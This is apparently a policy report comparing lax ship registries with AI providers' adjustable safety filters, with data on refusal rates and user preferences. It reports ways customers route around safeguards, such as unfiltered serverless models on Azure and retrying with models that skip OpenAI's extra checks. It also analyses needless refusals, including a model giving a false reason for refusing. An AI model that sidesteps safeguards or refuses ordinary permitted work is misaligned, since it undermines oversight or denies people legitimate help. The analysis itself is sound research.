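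The committee approved its first guidelines at that meeting, a year early. They advise registries to verify a ship's identity, insurance and true owner, and to confirm that its previous register has deleted it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* treats this as a big step, but the guidelines are voluntary, so a registry that profits from lax checks can ignore them. States also did not fully agree on the references to national sanctions, according to a summary by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's register. The committee postponed a single set of guidelines covering both registration and fraud, and work continues before its next session.

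Fraudulent registries have kept appearing while the committee deliberates. In August 2026 The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag* described schemes that moved to a new country as quickly as governments could issue warnings. This is compatible with the fall in CREA's figures because those figures cover only ships that carry Russian oil.

### The American inquiry

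In May 2025 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping in American foreign trade, opened an inquiry into whether other countries' ship registration rules create unfavourable conditions for that trade (*Investigation Into Flags of Convenience*, 2025). The commission said it was worried about a "race to the bottom" among flag states, according to gCaptain's *U.S. FMC Launches Investigation into Flags of Convenience Amid Growing Safety Concerns*.

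If the commission finds such conditions, it can charge a foreign carrier up to $1 million per voyage, limit its sailings to American ports or ban some of its cargoes, according to Tono's *Flags of Convenience Part Two*. So far the inquiry has not led to any of these measures. In mid-2026 the commission's chairman said only that the commission was reviewing the comments and deciding what to do next (*Testimony of Chairman DiBella Before Congress*).

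The Federal Maritime Commission moved faster against Spain, which had refused port entry to at least three American ships. It opened the case in December 2024 and by October 2026 had proposed a fee of $200,000 per voyage on Spanish-flagged vessels, according to MarineLink's *FMC Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions* (2026). Spain's refusals were specific acts by one government, whereas the harm from lax registration is spread across many flags and is harder to prove. A fee on every open registry would also fall on much of the shipping that American importers use, and even a large fee would not affect tankers that never visit the United States.

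### Whether a flag state can lose its authority

No country governs the high seas, so the law normally gives authority over a ship there only to its flag state. That state can keep other states from interfering with the ship, but it has to keep the ship in order. Some lawyers argue that a state loses this exclusive authority if it is unwilling to control its ships, as when its register knowingly accepts tankers it will not supervise. On this argument, other states could accept that the registration is valid but still board the ship and enforce the rules themselves.

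Refusing to defer to a flag has old precedents. In 1826 Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because Greece could not control them. In 1854 France refused to recognise a Swiss maritime flag, arguing that a landlocked country could neither control nor protect its ships.

The main legal obstacle is the 1999 tribunal ruling on the genuine link. Under that ruling, a state that doubts a flag state's control over a ship may report the matter to the flag state but may not disregard the flag. Supporters of the argument reply that the case concerned a missing link between owner and flag, not a flag state's deliberate refusal to supervise.

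Defenders of free navigation have a more practical worry about who decides whether a flag state is unwilling. If Denmark could declare Gabon unwilling and stop Gabon-flagged tankers, Iran could do the same to Panama's in the Strait of Hormuz. Boardings can also lead to retaliation. Russia sent a fighter jet to escort the tanker *Jaguar* and detained the Greek-owned *Green Admire* as it left an Estonian port. Unwillingness is hard to prove too, because a government may not know what the private company running its register is doing.

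Even if courts accepted the argument, it would not apply to most of the difficult cases. A falsely flagged tanker has no flag state with the authority to block action against it, and Russia could use its navy to protect tankers under its own flag. The remaining cases are ships on lenient but genuine registers, and several of those registers have removed sanctioned ships under diplomatic pressure.

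### Did sanctions or competition create the fleet?

A poor ranking on the European inspection lists doesn't threaten a tanker that sails between Russia and India, because port inspections constrain only ships that need to use the ports that carry them out. A rule for AI providers would be limited in the same way if customers could run an open-weight model instead.

It is less clear that the fleet is an example of a race to the bottom, because sanctions created most of the demand for these flags. Raghunandan and Wickenden found 134 vessels that changed flag within three months of coming under sanctions, and the timing suggests that their owners were not simply looking for cheaper surveys. Of the 113 shadow vessels that flew a false flag in the first three quarters of 2025, the great majority were under sanctions. Panama turned these ships away when it could have competed for them, which also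 counts against a race among the large registries.

Sanctions don't fully explain fraudulent and lenient flags. The fraud that the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported in 2017 came years before the price cap and involved fishing. The IMO's 529 falsely flagged ships include bulk carriers, container ships and smaller craft as well as tankers. Lenient flags also came from ordinary commerce, as private companies saw customers the established registries no longer wanted and sold them registrations.

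Ships became less safe whatever their owners' motives. An owner who only wants to escape the price cap may not object to lifeboat drills or hull surveys, but a ship that loses its flag can also lose its insurance and its classification society.

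## What AI providers let customers change, and how the defaults have moved

Providers' own documentation is the closest thing AI products have to the detention records that ports publish. It lists the settings a customer can choose, and older copies show how those settings have changed. Since 2024, Google has switched off its adjustable filters by default, while Microsoft has kept its filters on. OpenAI has loosened its cybersecurity safeguards, but only for customers it vets.

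These are only three American companies, and Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese providers may have moved differently. Researchers have tested how some of these other providers' models answer questions, but the answers don't show which settings a customer could have chosen.

### Google's filters, from medium to off

Customers' software sends requests to Google's Gemini models through a developer interface. By default in July 2024, the interface's filters blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being harmful. Customers could already loosen each filter to "Block none". Google described this default as a baseline that would suit most uses.

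By November 2025 Google had made "Block none" the default for its newer stable models and kept the medium threshold for the others. It had also added an "Off" setting, which stops the safety ratings as well as the blocking. The current version of Google's *Safety settings* lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

Google explains the setting this way: "Due to the model's inherent safety, additional filters are Off by default." It also says the model's default behaviour covers most uses, roughly what it said about the medium threshold in 2024. It gives no test results to support either statement.

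Customers get the new default when they upgrade. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the guide for its cloud service, Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released. Suppose the crime-fiction company built its app on a 2024 model and never opened the safety settings, so a medium filter checked its chapters. When a programmer switches the app to "gemini-2.5-flash", that filter turns off, although nobody at the company decided to remove it. The poisoner's chapter then reaches the reader unless the model refuses to write it or a fixed filter blocks it. A schoolbook publisher that made the same upgrade would also lose its filter.

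The fixed protections are harder to track. In both 2024 and 2026, Google said that it always blocks core harms "such as" content that endangers child safety. These pages don't give a complete list, so they can't show whether it has grown or shrunk.

Google has also changed the definition of hate speech it gives for its filters. In 2024 it defined hate speech as "rude, disrespectful, or profane" content. It now defines it as content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes. If the filter changed along with the definition, a customer who kept the medium threshold now blocks less than before, though much of the difference may be harmless profanity. It's also possible that the filter is the same and the new definition just describes it better.

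The documentation sometimes lags behind the service. In June 2026, the main text of the cloud guide listed "Off" as the default, but a code sample further down still labelled the medium threshold as the default. The copies therefore show the direction of the change more reliably than its exact date.

### Microsoft's default and its approval rule

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, with filters that rate text for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft's 2024 guide *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* lists a default that blocks text rated medium or high severity. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* listed the same default in December 2025, and Microsoft still listed it in May 2026.

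Google's developer interface and Microsoft's service both blocked text at "medium" in 2024, but they were not equally strict because the companies define the term differently. Google rates how likely a text is to be harmful, while Microsoft rates how serious the harm is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes worse violence.

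Any Azure customer can loosen the filters until they block only high-severity text, but turning a filter off requires approval. In June 2026 Microsoft accepted applications only from customers who had a Microsoft account team or belonged to an eligible programme. Its guides from 2024 and 2025 said that other customers had no way to acquire managed status. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) reported that Microsoft rejected at least one startup on those grounds in spring 2026. Only approved customers can apply to turn off abuse monitoring.

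Microsoft may once have let customers change less without approval. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI’s content management policy triggered wrongly*, quotes advice from a Microsoft support forum that customers needed approval even to block only high-severity text. By 2024 every customer could do this without approval. If the advice was accurate, Microsoft gave all customers a more permissive option without changing the default, as the economic model predicts when one provider can offer several settings.

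Microsoft has also tightened some defaults. In 2024 its filter against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was off by default. By December 2025 it was on by default, and so were the filters that catch copyrighted text and code. Customers can still turn off the jailbreak filter without approval. Google now offers a jailbreak filter too, but leaves it off by default.

A customer that can't switch off the filter on an OpenAI model might be able to avoid the approval rule by using a different model without a filter on the same cloud. In its guide to the wider range of models it hosts, Microsoft explains how customers can disable filtering on individual "serverless" connections, for which Microsoft manages the computers.

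### OpenAI's rules and its vetted customers

OpenAI relies less on adjustable filters and more on instructions. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, separates hard rules from defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that customers and users can override the defaults but not the hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. For example, a user who asks the model for a mocking speech about himself should generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, most of the document consists of guidelines that customers and users can override.

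OpenAI also has a free moderation filter, which its *Safety best practices* recommends to developers. A customer that adds no safeguards gets the model's trained behaviour and whatever checks OpenAI runs itself. Google's customers are now in much the same position by default.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI keeps its loosest settings for customers it has vetted. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access and showed how each handled requests about a known software flaw:

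1. An ordinary customer asks for working code that exploits the flaw. The default model refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system is affected.
2. A verified defender makes the same request and gets the code, along with a test server to run it against.
3. The defender then asks the model to run the attack on a live website. The model refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialists such as authorised penetration testers, writes a program for attacking live targets and tries it out on a vulnerable test service.

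OpenAI said it had trained the specialist version mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary one, so specialists were applying mainly to get fewer refusals.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red, which offers specialist models for work such as penetration testing. OpenAI said it added them because defenders had little time to prepare before attackers used AI at scale. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Blue customers would get GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails, and that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI may therefore have been responding to customers' complaints as well as to the threat.

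OpenAI has been more cautious with its more capable models. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed the release of Astra because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. In a later overview, OpenAI gave Blue customers Astra with its standard safeguards and offered reduced refusals only to Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives GPT-6 Cyber a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity risk, above the "High" rating of GPT-5.6 Cyber, and tells customers to register the network addresses they will use before sending requests.

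OpenAI can also suspend access if it detects suspicious activity. If a customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend access for the customer's whole organisation. This gives customers a strong reason to keep track of their own users.

Biology works in a similar way. In June 2026 OpenAI ran extra automated checks on some requests about biology or cybersecurity, and a series of flagged requests could trigger checks on everything an account sent. Customers could avoid the delay these checks caused by retrying with a faster but less capable model that didn't use them. Researchers at approved organisations could apply for access with fewer interruptions. OpenAI's *Safety checks* adds that OpenAI may block individual users whose activity involving biology or chemistry is suspicious.

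Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was expanding its cyber defence programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). OpenAI now also lets approved partners build its cyber models into their own security products and services, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

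Vetting lets a provider win customers who need loose safeguards without loosening them for everyone. How long this remains true depends on the approval criteria, which OpenAI sets and can relax. In May it said it expected access to broaden as its ways of verifying customers and monitoring misuse improved.

### The settings side by side

| Service | Default | Loosest setting | Who may choose it | What stays fixed |
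|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini developer interface | Off since Gemini 2.5; blocked medium probability and above in 2024 | Off | Everyone | Core harms, such as content that endangers child safety |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure | Blocks medium severity and above, as in 2024 | Off | Approved customers only; others can block only high severity | Usage terms |
| OpenAI, general use | The model's trained behaviour; moderation filter optional | Instructions that override most defaults | Everyone | Hard rules, such as no help with making a bomb |
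| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Standard safeguards | Specialist models that refuse less | Customers with separate approval | Monitoring and suspension |
| OpenAI, biology | Extra checks on some requests | Fewer interruptions | Researchers at approved organisations | Usage policies and other safeguards |

Google's defaults have become looser, but Microsoft's have not. The loosest available setting has changed less than Google's default, because both companies already offered a way to turn off blocking in 2024. Cybersecurity is the clearest exception, since OpenAI's vetted customers can now get help that its ordinary model refuses.

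### What deployed models refuse

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) measured refusals from July to September 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues, including 20 that China censors heavily. They asked each model to repeat every page, starting a new round about every two weeks, and also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter.

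| Model or filter | Refused or flagged, all pages | Refused or flagged, topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |

Dai and colleagues took GPT-5's lower refusal rate as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page as a reason, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5, so the apparent loosening almost disappears.

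Those refusals may not have been about length. GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for refusing to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages in more than 380 cases. GPT-5's refusal rate may also be too low, because newer models increasingly appear to comply without repeating the text, and Dai and colleagues left those replies out of the refusal rates. The figures therefore don't establish whether GPT-5 was looser, or by how much.

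OpenAI's models became stricter on some topics during those months, without any announcement from the company. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing 20% of them. That was only two pages, but GPT-4.1 also became stricter about abortion soon afterwards. To check GPT-4.1's change, Dai and colleagues sent some requests 100 times. The model refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. They suggest that political events may have prompted these changes but couldn't confirm it.

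DeepSeek, by contrast, refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, in both languages, and often returned an error reading "Content Exists Risk". Chinese law requires AI output to reflect "core socialist values", which probably explains much of the gap. Law can evidently keep a restriction in place even when foreign competitors don't apply it. This restriction is political censorship, though, so its persistence doesn't show that it protects anyone.

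*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tested one model from each of six providers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast. Each model received 17 questions about each of 400 books, half of which had faced formal attempts to restrict them in American schools or libraries. The models refused only 30 of the 40,800 requests, or 0.07%. Judging by the reported difference between the two groups, about 27 of those refusals concerned books that had faced such attempts.

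The models were more likely to attach a warning when discussing a restricted book, by between 8.4 percentage points (Claude) and 15.3 (Gemini). Yu and colleagues describe this as a shift from refusal to warning, but they measured the models only once, so they can't show that earlier models refused more. Their questions were also about books that people can lawfully buy and read, so the near-zero refusal rate may only mean that all six providers saw no reason to refuse. It is weak evidence of how the models would treat the poisoner's recipe.

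### Web chat and the developer interface

The public usually reaches a model through a chat website rather than the developer interface. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the two during one week in October 2025. They sent 100 statements to both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through each channel and received 400 replies. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics such as violence and crime. They changed none of the safety settings on the developer interface.

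GPT-4o, one of the AI models used as judges, rated 18% of the web replies from each service as moderated. On the developer interface, it rated 9% of Gemini's replies and 13% of GPT-5's as moderated. With 100 statements per channel, GPT-5's five-point difference could easily be chance, while Gemini's nine-point difference is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference.

The two AI judges often disagreed about what counted as moderation. Their agreement was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.17 for ChatGPT, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A separate classifier rated 82% of web replies and 58% of developer replies as moderated, far more than GPT-4o did. Both rated web replies as moderated more often than developer replies, so the direction of the difference is more credible than any of the percentages.

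Lipphardt and colleagues object that neither company discloses the difference, and that people with technical skills get less restricted answers. But there is a reasonable case for treating the channels differently. Anyone might use a chat website, including a child, whereas a business customer can add protections suited to its own users, though it may not do so.

An incident during the study suggests that a service still has some protection at its default settings. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Gemini as another judge through the developer interface, but it blocked every attempt to assess moderation, citing safety. Either the adjustable filters were still active or another layer had blocked the material.

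### From looser defaults to a race

Google's change of its default to "Off" is the best evidence in these records for a race to the bottom, but it doesn't fit the economic model well, since the model predicts more pressure on the loosest setting than on the default. Google's loosest setting already blocked nothing in 2024, so Google didn't need to change the default to keep customers who wanted no blocking.

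Microsoft's default stayed at medium throughout, so Google was not catching up with Microsoft either. Google may have been imitating OpenAI, which leaves its moderation filter for developers to add. It may also have been thinking of developers who try several models quickly without opening the settings. If Gemini blocks harmless text and a rival doesn't, such a developer may choose the rival without learning that Gemini's filter is adjustable. Competition could loosen a default in this way, but nothing Google has published shows that it did.

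Google's explanation is that better-trained models need fewer filters. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The model refuses 900 of the harmful ones, and the filter catches 80 of the remaining 100, so 20 get through. The filter also wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests, which is 9,990. Switching the filter off would end those mistakes but let 100 harmful requests through. To keep that number at 20 without the filter, a new model would have to refuse 980 harmful requests instead of 900.

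Google may have achieved an improvement of that size, but the Wikipedia and library-book tests can't confirm it because they used mostly harmless material. Only a test that sends the same harmful requests to the old and new services could. It would also need to include prompts designed to fool the model, since a separate filter is most useful when the model's training fails.

The example also shows why a provider might remove a filter even without rivals. The filter makes 9,990 mistakes to stop 80 harmful replies. Real filters make similar mistakes. Of the Wikipedia pages that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, 81.5% were flagged for violence, including a biography of Joe Biden that described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. Removing such a filter may please customers and reduce safety only a little, although the 80 harmful replies could matter more than all the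 mistakes if some of those replies are dangerous enough.

A filter can also change while the setting stays the same. In early 2026, an Azure customer at LG Electronics, jaehyung1.lee, reported that Microsoft's filter was giving low severity ratings to prompts it had previously rated high, although LG hadn't changed its settings. The customer asked whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. Outsiders can't easily tell, so they can't conclude from Microsoft's unchanged medium default that the filter still provides the same protection.

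Another possibility is that providers are passing responsibility to their customers. Microsoft makes customers responsible for making sure their products follow its code of conduct, and OpenAI's suspension rules encourage customers to monitor individual users. The stricter treatment of web chat fits this pattern. As in Tsoy's model, customers have a reason to take this responsibility seriously only if accidents cost them money.

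These explanations can all be true at once. Mistaken blocks annoy customers, who can then leave, and a better-trained model makes it safer to give customers what they want.

### What providers have not published

Google hasn't said how many customers had already chosen "Block none" before it became the default. The new default changed little in practice if most had, but if most had kept the medium filter, Google removed a layer of protection from many products, including some made for children.

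Google and Microsoft don't publish how many customers now run without filters, how many of those use their own moderation, or how often the filters block harmless text. Microsoft doesn't report how many requests it approves to turn filters off. OpenAI's figure of thousands of verified defenders described a planned expansion, and the company didn't say how many applicants it rejected or how many approved users it later suspended. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether customers usually loosen their safeguards when allowed to, or whether they choose a provider because it allows this.

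## Experiments and choice data on whether users prefer looser models

Competition can drive a race to the bottom only if customers favor providers with looser settings. Providers publish little about their customers' choices, so researchers have studied the people who use the models, mainly by recording which answers they vote for and whether they continue the conversation after a refusal. Few of these people are the business customers who choose a product's settings.

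### Votes on refused requests

Much of the evidence comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side and votes for one or declares a tie. The site picks the two models at random and hides their names, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), so a vote reflects the answers and not the brand.

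Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The categories included ethical refusals, where the model declines because of safety, law or propriety; technical refusals, where it lacks the information or ability to answer; and disclaimers, where it gives a warning and then attempts an answer.

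| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won when the rival answered normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers an answer's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for the models and for the length and relevance of the answers. Neither kind of refusal gives users what they asked for, so the difference suggests that people particularly dislike being refused on moral grounds.

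The penalty for refusing was smaller when the prompt was plainly sensitive. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% when OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% and 55% when it had not. Some of this difference may not reflect users' approval of the refusals, because two models are more likely to both refuse a dangerous prompt, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer. Pasch's breakdown by type of prompt doesn't separate out the cases where both models refused.

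Refusals of prompts about illegal activity won 15% of votes, compared with 5% for refusals of prompts flagged as violent. This difference would matter to the crime-fiction company, whose users mostly ask for violent scenes. But the published win, loss and tie rates for violent prompts are identical to those for sexual prompts, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

About 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal had not been flagged by the moderation filter, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the users' irritation was therefore with refusals that probably protected nobody, and a provider could remove many of them without allowing more harm.

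How much refusals lower a model's overall win rate also depends on how often they happen. If 2.7% of a model's answers are ethical refusals and each lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, the overall win rate falls by about one point. If the model refused one request in five, it would fall by more than seven. Being strict therefore hurts a provider that serves mainly novelists or security researchers much more than one with a broad range of users.

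### Softer and rarer refusals

Providers may be able to avoid much of the penalty by changing how a model refuses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight exchanges each, or 3,840 in total. Participants read a question and a motive to adopt. For example, they might be asking for classic jokes to compile a light-hearted book or to offend people. They then saw a reply that either answered in full or held back in one of four ways.

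The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

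A partial answer gives general information but omits details that someone could act on, and it doesn't mention refusing. Partial answers reduced participants' willingness to use the chatbot again by 1.2 points, compared with 3.0 points for flat refusals. Participants still preferred full answers, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive.

The experiment is better evidence about needless refusals than about necessary ones. The questions themselves were harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?", so almost any refusal would have seemed odd. None of them asked for dangerous information, such as a working poison recipe. People pretending to have a bad motive may also react differently from people who really have one.

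Partial answers also have a drawback, because users may rely on a vague reply without realising it is incomplete. But they let providers withhold dangerous details while annoying customers less. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they tested seldom answered this way. The reward models they tested, which score answers during training, often ranked partial answers below the other kinds of refusal.

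Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, varied how often an AI system refused to answer, though none of the refusals concerned safety. Their 599 participants each read 18 replies, of which none, two or four were refusals. Some refusals came with a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that it had found conflicting information.

On a five-point scale, participants gave unexplained refusals an average satisfaction score of about 1.2. Explaining the refusals raised the average to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

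Yet refusals didn't measurably change how participants rated the system overall, including whether they intended to use it again, so people may dislike a refusal without wanting to stop using the system. Only participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the systems that refused lower than the one that never did, by about 0.4 points.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to safety refusals, which Arena voters disliked more than technical refusals. The experiment's design may also have hidden an effect. In every group, half of the answers that weren't refusals were deliberately false, so even the system that never refused was poor, and participants had no rival system to switch to.

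### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured users' behaviour rather than their opinions, using public logs of conversations with 15 models. Simply comparing refused conversations with answered ones would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts may be less likely to continue the conversation, whatever the model replies. Kireyev's method instead relies on the randomness in how AI models choose their words, which means the same model may refuse a prompt one day and answer it the next.

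In one pair of conversations from the logs, two users sent Vicuna-13b the same request for a gangster's speech, "a little more violent". The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who sent another message. Kireyev compared many conversations with similar prompts, adjusting statistically for the remaining differences in content and risk, to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message in that conversation.

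Some models appeared in more than one set of logs, which gave 19 combinations of model and user group. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, it reduced a raw gap of 21 points to 3, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

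The effect also depended on who was using the model. The penalty for a refusal by GPT-4o was 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. In the logs for GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated the refused request or pushed it further, so users who stay in a conversation after a refusal are not necessarily satisfied.

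A user who stops typing doesn't necessarily leave the service. A refusal gives people little to follow up on, so they may close the window and return the next day with a different question. Kireyev measured only what happened within a conversation, not whether people cancelled their accounts. The logs also come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Within the GPT-4 line, the estimated effect of a refusal fell from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 9.8 for the January 2024 version, so the older figures may overstate the effect today.

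### A model of market shares

The most direct attempt to link refusals to competition is by Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*. They used Arena votes to estimate a discrete choice model, which works out how much people value each feature of an option from the choices they make. In outline, the method works like this:

1. A user decides whether to send a safe prompt or a risky one, meaning one that some models may refuse.
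2. The user then prefers whichever model offers the best response, taking into account both the quality of its answers and the chance that it will refuse.
3. The researchers look for the values of quality and refusals that best explain the recorded votes.
4. They change the models' refusal policies on paper and calculate how users' choices, and hence the models' market shares, would change.

They found that proprietary models, which companies keep under their own control, give better answers and have larger market shares than open-weight models, even though they refuse more often. Their refusals let weaker open-weight models compete for risky prompts, which reduces the leading models' share of the market. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models.

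Suppose an answer from a proprietary model is worth 2 to the average user, an answer from an open-weight model is worth 1, and a refusal is worth 0. Suppose also that the proprietary model refuses 80% of risky prompts and the open-weight model refuses 20%. On a risky prompt, the average user then gets an expected value of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the proprietary model and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from the open-weight model.

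Tastes differ, so some users pick the model with the lower average value. A standard formula allows for this by giving the proprietary model a share of 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its expected value minus its rival's and e is about 2.718. Its share is 73% on safe prompts, where d is 1, and 40% on risky prompts, where d is −0.4. If one prompt in five is risky, the proprietary model gets 67% of all prompts.

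| Refusal policy for risky prompts | Proprietary share of safe prompts | Proprietary share of risky prompts | Proprietary share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary refuses 80%, open-weight 20% | 73% | 40% | 67% |
| Both refuse 80% | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Both refuse 20% | 73% | 69% | 72% |

The better model gains when both providers adopt the same policy, whether strict or loose, because its rival's only advantage was that it refused less. It gains most when both are loose. In this example, the proprietary provider could win almost six points of market share by loosening its policy to match its rival's, which creates some pressure towards a race to the bottom. But a strict provider can also keep most of the market by offering better answers.

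Kireyev and Vitorino found that the stricter models had the larger shares, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that customers move to the loosest provider. But as with ship registration, the minority who choose a looser option could still cause much of the harm.

But votes are an imperfect guide to market shares. An Arena visitor pays nothing, can switch models without rewriting any software and isn't responsible for what the model produces. Arena votes are also much better at showing what strict providers lose than what they gain. A schoolbook publisher may choose a provider because it refuses certain requests, but Arena votes don't include that purchase. The publisher is one of the m customers who leave over a loose setting in the earlier economic model of two providers, and we can't estimate m from these votes.

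A uniform policy would also be hard to apply to open-weight models that people run and retrain themselves. Kireyev and Vitorino treat the choice of policy as a trade-off between safety and market concentration, and identify the policies that offer the best combinations of the two. A government might accept a more concentrated market in return for fewer dangerous answers, but it would need to know that such answers had become rarer.

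### Why people choose an assistant

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven AI assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% had used at least two in the past six months and 53% at least three. If people send only their risky requests to the looser of two assistants, subscriber numbers won't show that those requests have moved.

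Of 170 comments about frustrations, 26 (15%) complained about censorship, fewer than the 22% that complained about invented facts. The censorship complaints were disproportionately about ChatGPT and Claude, yet these two had the highest average satisfaction, at about 3.8 out of 5. Grok, the only assistant whose users rated its content policy as their main reason for choosing it, scored 3.5. Twenty-one respondents had switched to Gemini as their main assistant, 14 to Claude and six to Grok.

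Content policy appears to attract a minority of users based on these numbers, but the samples are too small to rank the assistants. Only 26 people rated Grok, and Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. The question about content policy also didn't distinguish between wanting a looser policy and wanting a stricter one. The researchers assume that Grok's users wanted a looser one, which is plausible given the complaints about other assistants.

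### What business buyers want

Businesses and their users may want different things, so users could vote for the opposite of what a business would buy. A bank might prefer a chatbot that declines to recommend investments, even if most of its clients would vote for one that names a stock, because the bank would have to deal with the complaints if the stock collapsed.

For other businesses, refusals are mainly a drawback. Kireyev gives companion apps and role-play sites as examples of products whose users often send sensitive prompts. If an app's model refuses in 10% of conversations and each refusal lowers the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points, the average chance across all conversations falls by about 0.8 points. For a homework helper that refuses in 0.5% of conversations, the drop is about 0.04 points. The first app therefore has some reason to look for a looser provider,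 but the homework helper has almost none.

Even the first business may not know how much it is losing. As Kireyev points out, a company that rents a model can't retrain it to refuse less and compare the two versions. It can try another provider's model, but the quality, style, speed and price will change too. Adjustable filters allow a cleaner test, because a company can run the same model with a filter on for some users and off for others. But this test doesn't measure the effect of refusals that come from the model's training.

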